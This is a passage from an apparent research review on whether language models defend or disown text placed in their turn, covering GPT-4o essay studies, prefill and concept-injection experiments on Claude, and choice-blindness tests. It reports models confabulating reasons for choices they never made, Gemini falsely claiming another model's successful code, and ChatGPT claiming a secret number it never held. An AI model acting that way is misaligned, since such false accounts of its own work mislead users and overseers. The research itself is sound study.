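Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a model does depends on its context, so "context window effects" cannot be an alternative to an explanation that appeals to a self. They also repeated the first study three times, adding a comparison between conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the essay and conversations in which the user's message supplied it. They ran this comparison on the chat website, then through the API, and finally with the whole exchange pasted into one message that labelled each part as the model's or the user's. Each time, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved toward the essay's position, whether the model or the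 user supplied the essay.

These results show that a model's ratings can shift even when it has written nothing, as the content hypothesis predicts, but authorship could still make a difference. To rule that out, Cummins and colleagues would need to show that the shifts were about equally large with and without authorship, and their commentary doesn't estimate the difference. Even equal shifts could have different causes. A user who supplies an essay praising Putin may seem to admire him, and GPT-4o may adjust its ratings to agree. Lehr and colleagues noticed something similar in their pilots, where GPT-4o rated Putin more highly after a user called him underrated.

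Language models can treat the same text differently depending on its apparent author. GPT-5.2 was more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn, and Gemma stopped favouring its first answer when researchers credited that answer to another model. Cummins and colleagues also deny that the model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. They may be right about essays on Putin, but this is too strong as a general claim about language models.

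The three experiments did not vary choice, so they don't contradict the main result of the second study. Cummins and colleagues instead dispute that result by arguing that models respond to many arbitrary details of a prompt, and that nothing shows the offer of a choice is different. But there is no reason to expect an arbitrary detail to raise ratings after praise and lower them after criticism, which is the pattern Lehr and colleagues found once they had allowed for a slight general rise in ratings under choice. Such a regular effect is easier to explain by what the model has learned about people who choose and people who obey, and this explanation doesn't require a motive.

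In their reply, Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person, because they had written about mimicry, not sentience. They also report new data that they say "invalidate" the commentary's evidence. To refute the claim that authorship is irrelevant, data would have to show that an essay shifts GPT-4o's stated attitude more when GPT-4o wrote it than when the user supplied the same words. Both the role hypothesis and the motive hypothesis predict such an authorship effect, so finding one would not favor either.

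Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Lehr and colleagues used "cognitive consistency" in the title of their January 2025 preprint and "cognitive dissonance" in the version the journal *PNAS* published that May. In Festinger's theory, dissonance is a state of discomfort, which neither side measured.

### Simulated participants on another model

Lehr told Dolan that he did not know whether other models would show these effects. Several studies of "cognitive dissonance" in language models did not test whether arguing for a position changes a model's attitude. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) gave five models contradictory prompts, and Qi and Lerman showed models evidence against a view they had expressed.

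In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2, an earlier open-weight model from Google, to play participants in three classic experiments, including the one in which Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to call a dull task enjoyable. Each simulated participant had a personality and invented memories, and a separate part of the program narrated events. In one run, a participant called Priya spent half an hour turning pegs, then the experimenter offered her $5 to tell the next person, Bob, that she had enjoyed it.

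The participants' attitudes did not change in any condition when Gemma simply continued the story, but they did when the researchers made the model follow steps taken from a psychological theory. In the version based on Festinger, the model listed the participant's attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts, and recorded discomfort if one seemed important. It then proposed three ways to resolve the conflict and added the most plausible one to the participant's memories. In the version based on Bem, the model answered three questions about the participant's own behaviour, and the process involved no discomfort. Both versions reproduced the human results, so different processes can produce the same behaviour.

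The success of these versions is weak evidence about Gemma itself, because the researchers wrote the steps and adjusted the simulations by hand until the results were stable. The failure of the plain version is more informative. It suggests that a model does not automatically reproduce dissonance effects just because its training text describes them, which is some evidence against the idea that GPT-4o was simply following the textbooks. But the two results do not contradict each other, because Gemma 2 and GPT-4o are different models, and agreeing to tell a short lie produces a much smaller amount of one-sided text than writing a 600-word essay.

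### A second investment after the first one fails

Essays take little effort to write, and GPT-4o faced no consequences for wrong ratings. Investment decisions are a harder test, because sticking to an earlier decision can lose money. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, some participants chose which of a company's two divisions should receive research funds, while others learned that someone else had chosen. After hearing how the chosen division had performed, both groups divided a further sum between the two divisions. Participants gave the division that was funded first the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*, and a common explanation is that people want to justify their first decision.

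Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave this task to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In half of 2,000 trials, o4-mini allocated $10 million to one division, saw five years of results, and then divided $20 million. In the other half, it played a new executive whose predecessor had made the first allocation. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that the originally funded division received in the second allocation.

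| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | 5.18 | 14.19 |

The division's results affected how much money o4-mini gave it far more than who had chosen the division. After poor results, the model gave only about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen itself than to one it had inherited. The difference was statistically reliable (d = −0.54), but in the opposite direction to Staw's finding that responsibility for the first decision makes people persist.

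The two conditions differed in more than responsibility. When o4-mini had made the first investment, the researchers also warned it that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. The warning could make the model more likely to abandon a failing division, and so hide some tendency to persist. Also, o4-mini picked the first division in one condition, while the researchers assigned it at random in the other.

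Moving the money is also not clearly inconsistent. The researchers asked o4-mini to invest according to future earnings both times, and an executive who follows that rule should switch when the prospects change. The result therefore counts against a motive to justify earlier decisions more than against a motive to avoid contradicting earlier statements. It is also weak evidence against the role hypothesis. Models' training data includes descriptions of people continuing to put money into failing investments, but most of these present it as a mistake, so a model playing a competent executive could have learned to avoid it.

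Barkett and colleagues did find persistence in two other experiments. In one, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment before deciding. The pair persisted in 99.2% of 251 trials when the researchers described them as equals, and in 46.2% of 249 trials when one made the decision and the other only advised. No pair had inherited the first decision, so the experiment cannot show that responsibility for that decision made them persist.

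The figures from that experiment are also inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report that the pairs gave one of the divisions an average of 99.2% of the money in the first condition and 46.2% in the second, exactly the same as the rates of persistence. Those shares would average about 73% across all trials, but they report an overall share of 48.7%. The large contrast between equal and unequal pairs is therefore uncertain.

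In the other experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The character was going through a divorce, had a child's university fees to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and 60% or more in nearly all of the 2,000 trials. But o4-mini had made none of the character's earlier decisions, and the stock options gave the character a financial reason to support the division. The experiment cannot separate loyalty to past decisions from self-interest without a comparison in which the same person had the same problems but no history of supporting the division. The result does show that a model will persist when its character has good reasons to.

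### Predictions that remain untested

The experiments with GPT-4o test whether the apparent author and the offer of a choice affect later ratings, and the first investment experiment tests whether a model will pay to stand by its own decision. A consistency motive also predicts that a model will defend its past words less if it can restore consistency another way, but no experiment here tests this on a model's own behaviour. Matyas and colleagues came closest, by having simulated participants affirm an important personal value. This can reduce or remove the usual attitude change in people, and it did the same in simulated participants that followed the steps of a theory. The plain version of Gemma showed no attitude change that the affirmation could reduce.

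GPT-4o would be a better subject because it did change its ratings. After the essay on Putin, researchers could have it write a paragraph about a value such as honesty in some conversations and about a neutral subject in others. If both paragraphs reduced the shift equally, the extra text between the essay and the ratings would be enough to explain the reduction. If only the paragraph about honesty reduced it, that would be better evidence of a motive, though a model trained on research about self-affirmation might produce the same result. The test would be more convincing if it used a way of resolving the conflict that no textbook describes.

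It is also unknown whether writing the essay affects more than GPT-4o's stated opinion of Putin. All the questions asked for that opinion, and a speaker who has just praised him might feel bound to sound consistent when giving it. Researchers could instead ask for a forecast of Russia's economic growth, or have GPT-4o choose sources for an encyclopedia article about Putin. If the essay changed these too, its effect would extend beyond the ratings, but praise in the context could cause this without any motive to be consistent. If only the ratings changed, GPT-4o would be maintaining a position in conversation while still using its usual knowledge for other tasks.

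## Answers placed in the model's turn: accepted, resisted or disowned

GPT-4o wrote its own essays about Putin, even when researchers told it which side to take. Experimenters can instead fill a model's turn with words it would almost never produce, then ask it about them. If the model gives a reason for choosing those words, the reason must be false, because the experimenter chose them. Psychologists call this a *confabulation*, an explanation that sounds sincere but does not identify what caused the behaviour.

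### An unrelated word in Claude's turn

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models would accept a word they had not chosen. The user showed the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey filled in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The user then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

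The models typically called the word an accident. This required no special insight, because a word unrelated to the sentence looks like a slip to any reader, and the question itself suggests one. A model can also call a word an accident without noticing that somebody else wrote it. To find out what the answer depended on, Lindsey changed the model's activations before the word and left the visible text unchanged.

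This required a pattern for each concept. For "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before Claude replied to a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The remaining pattern roughly represents bread as a subject the model is about to discuss. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations while it processed the user's sentence. This is a form of activation steering called *concept injection* in the paper.

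Injecting the matching concept made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to call the word an accident. In one example, it said it had meant the word and confidently gave a plausible reason for thinking of it. In the "bread" example, it also invented a reason, but then seemed to find it bizarre and backed away from it.

The full test used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply called the word accidental. A reply that first accepted the word and then retreated still counted as acceptance. Lindsey also cut the replies off after 20 tokens, so some that accepted the word might have retreated later.

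Any disturbance to the activations might have confused the model into accepting the word, so Lindsey also tried injecting a randomly chosen concept. The matching concept reduced the "accident" answers more than the random one did. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word, while the model was reading the user's question, had no similar effect. The presence of a pattern for bread was therefore not enough on its own to make the model more willing to accept "bread".

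Lindsey compared nine released Claude models and found the largest effect in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of them. Many of the others showed it to some degree. For each model, though, Lindsey reported the best result from many combinations of layer and injection strength. Picking the best of many noisy results makes an effect look larger than it is, so the weaker effects may be partly due to chance. The models also differ in many ways besides capability, including their post-training.

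### What the model may be checking

A model could decide whether it had meant a word by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by looking back at the prediction it had made just before the answer. Lindsey thinks Opus 4.1 relies at least partly on the earlier prediction. By attending to the results stored for earlier tokens, the network could compare the word that appeared with the word it had been about to write. If the two match, the model treats the word as intended.

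The words and the markup were the same with and without the injection, so they cannot explain why the answers differed. But the result does not show that the model consulted a stored intention. Lindsey injected the pattern at the words of the user's sentence, which may have changed the model's understanding of that sentence. If the model now represented a sentence about a painting as also being about bread, "bread" would be a sensible answer to the user's question even if the model was judging it afresh. Lindsey checked how well the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, but copying a sentence and representing its subject may rely on different activations. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between the two explanations.

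A related experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction* is less artificial because it uses activations from real prompts. The researchers asked a model to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. When the question left the topic open, the model chose one and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's words with those from a question about a specific topic, such as haggis, and the model reported a prefill that had not happened. When they prefilled text about the specific topic and made the same replacement, the model no longer noticed the prefill.

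These stored results contain the request as well as any plan for answering it, so the model may have compared its answer with what the user seemed to have asked rather than with what it had intended to say. Even so, both experiments show that a model's acceptance of an answer depends partly on a hidden trace of its earlier processing, which an experimenter can fake.

The experiments also make a simple consistency motive less plausible. If Claude had a strong goal of standing by whatever appeared in its turn, it should have defended "bread" even without the injection. This is a weak test, because saying "bread" doesn't commit the model to any position and the user offers an easy excuse. The invented reasons are compatible with the role hypothesis, since someone who meant to say a word can usually explain why.

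### How far the critics' objections reach

Critics of Lindsey's paper have focused on another of its experiments, in which the user told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model could pass this test by noticing that something was odd, without knowing that the oddity was in its activations. They used open-weight models because they had no access to Claude's activations. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a particular concept. Llama 3.1 70B reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When they asked the models to choose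 between a change to the prompt, a change to the activations and no change, Llama performed near chance, and Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of change apart.

A general sense that something is odd does not explain the prefill result. That sense should make a model more likely to say that something has gone wrong, but the matching concept made Claude less likely to say so. The random concept, though just as artificial, did not have this effect.

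Singh and colleagues also make a more general objection, which does apply to the prefill test. Every calculation in a network uses activations, so a result can depend on them without the model monitoring itself. A model also uses its activations to judge whether a review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. Checking "bread" against an earlier prediction may be equally ordinary, because keeping track of which tokens were expected helps a network predict the next ones. This objection weakens the claim that Claude introspects. It matters less for explaining why models accept answers, because the injection changed what Claude accepted whether or not the process counts as introspection.

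*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can often detect that a researcher has injected something but cannot identify what it is. The study tested two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". The models seemed to detect a disturbance and then guess a common, concrete word.

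If the prefill test relied on the same process, a random concept should have worked as well as the matching one. The process in that test must use the injection's content at least enough to compare it with the prefilled word, though comparing two concepts may be easier than naming one. Lindsey also found that in Opus 4.1 the prefill test was sensitive to injections slightly over halfway through the network, while the other test was sensitive to injections about two-thirds of the way through. The two abilities may therefore be separate, and Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusions to detecting injections.

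One of their experiments did include a prefilled word. Before asking about injected thoughts, they replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok." with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." Without an injection, the strange word did not lead either model to report an injected thought. With an injection, the word helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Qwen's largest improvements were 17.7 percentage points in naming and 11.4 in detection. The models apparently used the visible word to guess the injected concept. Claude's stated reason for saying "bread" may likewise be a guess from the available text and activations.

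### Preferences the model does not hold

A single word gives a model little to defend. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted arguments into the model's turn for options it does not normally prefer. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions about everyday choices, such as whether to grow tomatoes or herbs on a balcony, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates and restored a few. They asked each model seven versions of every question and kept only the questions on which it made the same choice every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

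The researchers then inserted text in favour of the option the model normally rejected. They added either unfinished reasoning that leaned towards that option, the first 25 or so words of an answer supporting it, or a complete answer in an earlier turn, after which the user asked for one final choice. In the main tests, the same model had written the inserted text in a separate session, with instructions to argue for that option, so the wording was fairly close to the model's own.

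Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 48.6% of cases when the researchers altered its reasoning. It did so in about a third of cases when the inserted answer was in an earlier turn, and least often when the inserted text was the start of its answer. A few sentences therefore overturned a stable preference about half the time or more. Opus 4.5's interface does not let outsiders edit its hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the altered reasoning in visible text at the start of its reply. The result might differ for reasoning that the model treats as private.

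The experiment shows that inserted text can change a choice, but not how much the text's position in the assistant's turn contributes, because the researchers did not test the same arguments in the user's message. The content hypothesis could therefore explain the cases where Opus 4.5 went along with the inserted text.

A preference can also persist after an insertion without the model detecting anything wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inserted argument multiplies the odds in favour of tomatoes by 50. If the model originally preferred herbs by 999 to 1, the odds are still about 20 to 1 for herbs, and it picks herbs 95% of the time. If it preferred herbs by only 9 to 1, the odds become 9 to 50, and it picks herbs 15% of the time. Both preferences could pass the researchers' filter, which requires the same pick seven times in a row, because a model that picks herbs 90% of the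 time will do that almost half the time.

This explanation fits a further test, in which the researchers brought back questions that Opus 4.5 had answered less consistently. The model resisted the insertion more often when its original answers were more consistent, but it was no better at recognizing that someone had inserted the text.

### Recognizing an insertion and resisting it

After each reply, the researchers asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. Opus 4.5 never reported an insertion when there was none. The table shows its results when the inserted text opposed its preference.

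| Where the text was | Recognized the insertion | Resisted without recognizing it | Recognized it but went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 28% | 4% |

Across all eight models tested, the correlation between recognizing insertions and resisting them was only 0.08. It was probably this low partly because the calculation included four models that almost never recognized an insertion. It also included insertions that argued for what the model already preferred, which gave it nothing to resist.

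Within a single condition, recognizing an insertion and resisting it can be related. The figures for altered reasoning imply that Opus 4.5 returned to its preference in about two-thirds of the cases where it recognized the insertion, compared with fewer than two-fifths of the others. But recognition may not have caused the resistance, because the researchers asked about insertions only after the model had replied. In one case, Opus 4.5 answered "Freshwater" after inserted reasoning that favoured saltwater. When asked, it cited the contradiction between that reasoning and its answer as a sign of tampering, so the evidence it cited came from its own resistance.

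Style seems mainly to affect whether a model disowns a text, while disagreement with the model's usual preference mainly affects whether it resists. When other models reworded the insertions but kept the arguments, the three Claude models recognized many more of them, but resistance hardly changed overall. The researchers also gave each model five of its own ordinary replies to imitate when writing the insertions. Opus 4.5 then recognized only 6% of the insertions in its reasoning and none of the others, though its resistance fell by less.

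How the researchers asked about insertions also mattered. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it recognized up to 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Models rarely mentioned insertions unless asked about them. In a separate test, 14 models continued conversations in which the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement unprompted. A model that builds on inserted text may therefore be able to recognize it as foreign if asked.

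In another test, a system message warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might not be its own. This raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points. A motive to stay consistent could explain the increase, because the warning lets the model blame someone else for an answer. But the message also told Opus 4.5 not to let inserted text steer it, so the model may have been following instructions. When the earlier turn really was its own, the warning raised the share of changed answers from 1% to 12%.

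### Explaining an answer while giving it up

Opus 4.5 sometimes continued the inserted text before returning to its own preference. In one case, the insertion praised colour-coded folders for helping people recognize things "in ways that text labels simply". Opus 4.5 finished the sentence with "cannot match", then said it would actually lean towards text labels. A word such as "actually" or "honestly" marked the change in 62.6% of the 596 replies where it returned to its preference. When the insertion was in an earlier turn, it gave its preferred answer without mentioning the change in 53.3% of such replies.

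Sometimes Opus 4.5 treated the inserted answer as its own and explained it. In one conversation, the inserted answer was an open-plan workspace rather than a private nook. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 chose the nook and said its first answer had "leaned toward what sounds good socially". This explanation was a confabulation, because Opus 4.5 had never chosen the open-plan workspace.

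The researchers saw more of this with 331 questions about ethics and about statements that an AI might endorse. Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the altered reasoning but was barely better than chance at recognizing it. One inserted answer was that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 then said that waking her was acceptable and described its first response as "overthinking it to an absurd degree". In the 493 replies to these questions where it resisted an insertion, Opus 4.5 almost never attributed the inserted text to anyone else.

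In these cases, Opus 4.5 rationalized an answer without defending it. If it were motivated to defend past answers, we would expect it to have defended this one. A broader motive to be consistent could produce such excuses, because "overthinking" explains how one speaker could reasonably have given both answers. But a consistency motive would not easily explain why Opus 4.5 so often changed its answer without comment. The role hypothesis can account for both the excuses and the unexplained changes, since people sometimes explain a change of mind and sometimes just give the new answer.

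### Claiming successful work

Whether a model says it wrote something may also depend on how good the work is. In another test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, six models each worked on 50 coding tasks. The researchers then showed the models records of this work, all in the assistant's turns, and asked whether they had produced it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6, however, disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes.

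People also tend to take credit for success, and psychologists usually call this self-serving. But a model could favour successful work without wanting credit, if it thinks it is better at the task than the likely alternatives. As an invented example, suppose that half of the records are the model's own, and that it solves 70% of tasks while other models solve 50%. The probability that a successful record is its own is then

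0.70 / (0.70 + 0.50) ≈ 0.58,

while for a failed record it is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) ≈ 0.38.

A model that reasoned correctly from these figures would claim successes more readily than failures, and should do the reverse if the other models were better at programming.

Across four wordings of the question, GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 41% to 58% and Gemini's from 46% to 57%, where guessing would score 50%. The models had so little other evidence that even a weak assumption about ability could change their answers. Failed attempts may also contain more errors and dead ends, which could make them look less like the model's usual work. Here the quality of the work affects who the model thinks wrote it. This is the reverse of self-attribution bias, in which a model rates work more highly because it appears to be its own.

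The results do not settle whether the claims are self-serving. Researchers could give GPT-5.2 its own and the other models' success rates on these tasks. If it still claimed more of the successes when shown that the others do better, inference from ability would not explain why. Researchers could also ask a different model to guess which records are GPT-5.2's. If that model attributed the same successes to GPT-5.2, the pattern could be explained without a self-serving motive.

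## Reasons given for choices the model never made

Claude Opus 4.5 made excuses for picking an open-plan workspace, although a researcher had written that choice into its turn. People also explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the 15 choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not object, and many explained what they liked about the face. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

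### People who explained the wrong photograph

The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) as they happened. The total rises to at most 26% if it includes every swap they picked out afterwards, including doubtful cases. Similar faces were no harder to tell apart in this experiment than dissimilar ones.

Some of the reasons had to be confabulations, because they mentioned a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others must have come from the original choice. For example, a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Raters compared explanations of swapped choices with explanations of real ones and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion.

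Participants could give these reasons without any motive to defend past choices. If they believe they are holding the photograph they picked, they have no inconsistency to resolve. The experimenter has asked for a reason, and they can find one by looking at the face in front of them. Bem's self-perception theory describes this well, since an observer asked why somebody had picked that photograph would also look at it and guess. But Johansson and colleagues write that their experiment supports no conclusion about the mechanism.

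Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. The participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Once they knew about the swaps, they correctly picked out about 83% of those they had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at these pictures, which suggests surprise. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway.

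This weakens the earlier finding without overturning it. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as Johansson and colleagues had, participants later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps. They may have missed the others or forgotten them. People may also stay silent for different reasons when a computer shows the wrong picture than when a person hands it to them. But anyone who noticed the swap and made up a reason in order to be cooperative was not showing choice blindness or defending the choice.

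### Swapped ratings of chatbot replies

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of replies, so choice blindness could affect the training data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online participants. Each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and selected the better reply in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page labeled the rejected reply as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

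Participants who did not object to the swap only sometimes made up reasons for the wrong reply. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the justification fitted the reply the participant had chosen, in 21.0% it fitted the swapped reply, and in 35.5% it was too vague to fit either. One participant had chosen a reply about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The swapped reply wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

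The participants may not have had strong preferences. Their choices agreed with existing human ratings of the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it, so the 9% leaves out anyone who noticed but said nothing.

### Telling a model it preferred the other reply

Wu then tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of replies. Each model first chose a reply from each pair and gave its reasons. In the main condition, the user then calmly misstated the model's choice, for example by writing "Great, so you preferred Response A" to a model that had chosen B, and asked what made A stronger. In another condition, the user stated the choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider.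 In a control condition, the user stated the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

Another language model judged whether each answer corrected the user or accepted the other reply as better. The table shows how often the models accepted the other reply.

| What the model's first turn contained | What the user did | How often models accepted the other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and reasons | Calmly named the wrong reply | At most 1.5% in nine models, and 4.1% to 33.0% in the other six |
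| Choice only | Calmly named the wrong reply | Significantly more often in four models (from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1) and less often in one |
| Choice and reasons | Named the right reply but pressed for the other | Median of 91.4% across 13 models |

The last row leaves out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error exposed them to a false account of their choice as well as pressure.

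A model that accepted the false account could reverse its reasons. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the user in 99 of 100 cases. In the other case, it had chosen reply B because it steered the conversation towards practical steps, and had criticized reply A as vague and repetitive. After the user told the model it had chosen A, it praised A as focused and clear and called B's change of direction a confusing tangent.

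Wu calls this choice blindness too, but each model's true choice was still in its context, whereas the human participants could no longer see which reply they had selected. A person who trusts the page would explain the choice shown there, whether they were going along with the experimenter or standing by what they took to be their own choice. A model that deferred to the user would explain why A was better, while one that defended its own answer would reply that it had chosen B.

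When DeepSeek-V3 invented reasons for A, then, it was supporting the user's account over its own earlier answer. This is almost the reverse of doubling down, though it also produces a confident explanation of a choice the model did not make. It may not even involve a false belief about the past, because the user had asked what made A stronger, and a model can argue for A without checking who preferred it.

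The nine models that nearly always corrected the user were not necessarily defending their answers either, because the transcript showed that the user was wrong, and an accurate assistant would say so whoever had made the choice. To test whether ownership matters, researchers could credit the first choice to another model and then have the user misreport it. If the models corrected the user just as often, accuracy would explain the corrections. Kumaran and colleagues changed the attribution this way when they studied whether Gemma kept an answer, but no user misreported the answer in their experiment.

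The pressure condition is better evidence about whether models defend their answers, because the user correctly stated what the model had chosen and then disagreed. Most models gave up their choice almost every time. This fits Gemma's overreaction to contradiction. Two sentences of disagreement were enough to change the models' answers, so any motive to defend them must have been weak. But the choices were often matters of taste, and it is more reasonable to defer to a user about which of two chatbot replies is better than about whether 9677 is prime.

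Wu also reports that models accepted the false account more often when their original preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had disagreed with the human rating of the pair, regardless of how confident the model was. In those cases, the reply that the user wrongly named as the model's choice was also the one people had preferred, so the models may have accepted the false account partly because that reply was better.

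### When the model's reasons are missing

In the choice-only condition, Wu had each model give only a label in its first turn, such as "Choice: B". The study's summary reports a rise to over 50%, which matches DeepSeek-R1's result, but 11 of the 15 models showed no significant increase. Six models detected the false account almost perfectly with or without their reasons.

Wu concludes that some models detect a false account by shallow text matching, while others reread the two replies. But the letter B was still there, so a model that only compared the user's claim with its own label should have noticed the difference. Conditioning may be a simpler explanation, because a paragraph arguing for B makes a sudden case for A much less likely to follow than a single letter does. The paragraph would have this effect even if the model did not treat it as its own, so the result does not distinguish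 the content hypothesis from the others.

Wu also removed DeepSeek-R1's hidden reasoning from the conversation, leaving only a letter. The model then had no record of why it had preferred B, so any explanation it gave in its next turn, even a correct defence of B, would have been new.

### A secret choice that did not exist

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) studied models that, unlike the model in Wu's experiment, had made no choice. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". The experimenter's software filled in that response, and a later message asked which option the model had chosen.

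Every run of this game contains the same tokens up to the final question, so the network ends up in the same state. Suppose the model then gives option 7 a probability of 0.3 and option 3 a probability of 0.2. It will answer 7 in about 30% of runs and 3 in about 20%, but the runs are identical until the software samples the answer. When the model answers 7, it therefore cannot be reporting a choice it made earlier in that run. In the experiment, the answers were spread across all ten options.

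This argument does not rule out a choice that is the same in every run. A model could choose option 7 whenever it reads this prompt, but it would then report 7 nearly every time. The spread of answers is evidence against such a strong commitment, though the model could still lean towards some options.

When the context contained a choice, the models' answers reliably matched it. If the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov also let the software sample an option and added it to the conversation as the model's choice. In about 99% of these runs, the model's later answers favoured that option.

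Shkolnikov describes this as the model's preference following its choice, but "preference" here means the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability when asked what it chose, not that the model came to like the option. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that earlier studies had found this effect in people, who prefer an option more after an experimenter falsely presents it as their choice. The 99% figure shows only that the models could read their record, which they would do even without a consistency motive.

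The models also explained whichever choice was recorded in the conversation. Shkolnikov asked the model why it had chosen its option and had it begin with "I chose index N because", replacing N with the option's number. The software had picked the option by random sampling, so a reason that first appeared afterwards could not have caused the choice. Shkolnikov scored the explanations by the number they contained, so the result shows which choice the models explained but not how plausible their reasons were.

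In a control condition, the experimenter wrote in the instructions, before the game began, that the model had chosen option 8 because it was even-numbered. When asked why, the models gave that reason, so they can report an earlier reason if one is in the context. But this reason was no more genuine than the others, since the experimenter had made it up and no choice had depended on it.

The experiment also offers another explanation for Luo and colleagues' finding that a model's belief about its secret choice drifts during a guessing game. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the model was only instructed to choose, and almost none when the context stated a choice. The apparent drift in belief may occur because the model never made a choice and produces a new answer each time it is asked.

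### Games with a missing secret

The same problem affects ordinary chatbots. In the game Bulls and Cows, one player secretly chooses a number with five different digits and tells the other how many digits of each guess are right, and how many of those are in the right place. For *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. ChatGPT claimed each time to have chosen a number, but its answers contradicted one another in every game, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh turns. When a game ended, it either said it had forgotten the number or gave one that conflicted with most of its earlier answers.

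Even consistent answers would not have shown that the model had chosen a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never chooses one. For each guess, the host randomly picks a number that fits all its earlier answers and scores the guess against it. This host never contradicts itself, and a simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average to finish the game, the same as against a host with a real secret. Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions works the same way. But consistency is hard to maintain this way. A simulated host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games.

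ChatGPT's contradictions are weak evidence about whether it has a motive to be consistent, because it may have tried to be consistent and failed. They show that it can claim to have chosen a number even when no single number fits all its later answers. A model could keep a chosen number secret in its hidden reasoning, but only if it writes the number there and the software preserves that reasoning between turns.

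*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) gives a similar result with words. In one conversation, GPT-5.1 tells the user that it is thinking of a secret word and that the word contains no "A". When the user asks for complete honesty, it replies that no word was stored and that its claim to be thinking of one "was role-play". This is a better account than an invented word, but it need not come from self-examination, since GPT-5.1 could have learned from its training text that language models have no hidden place to store a word between turns.

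### Testing a stated reason

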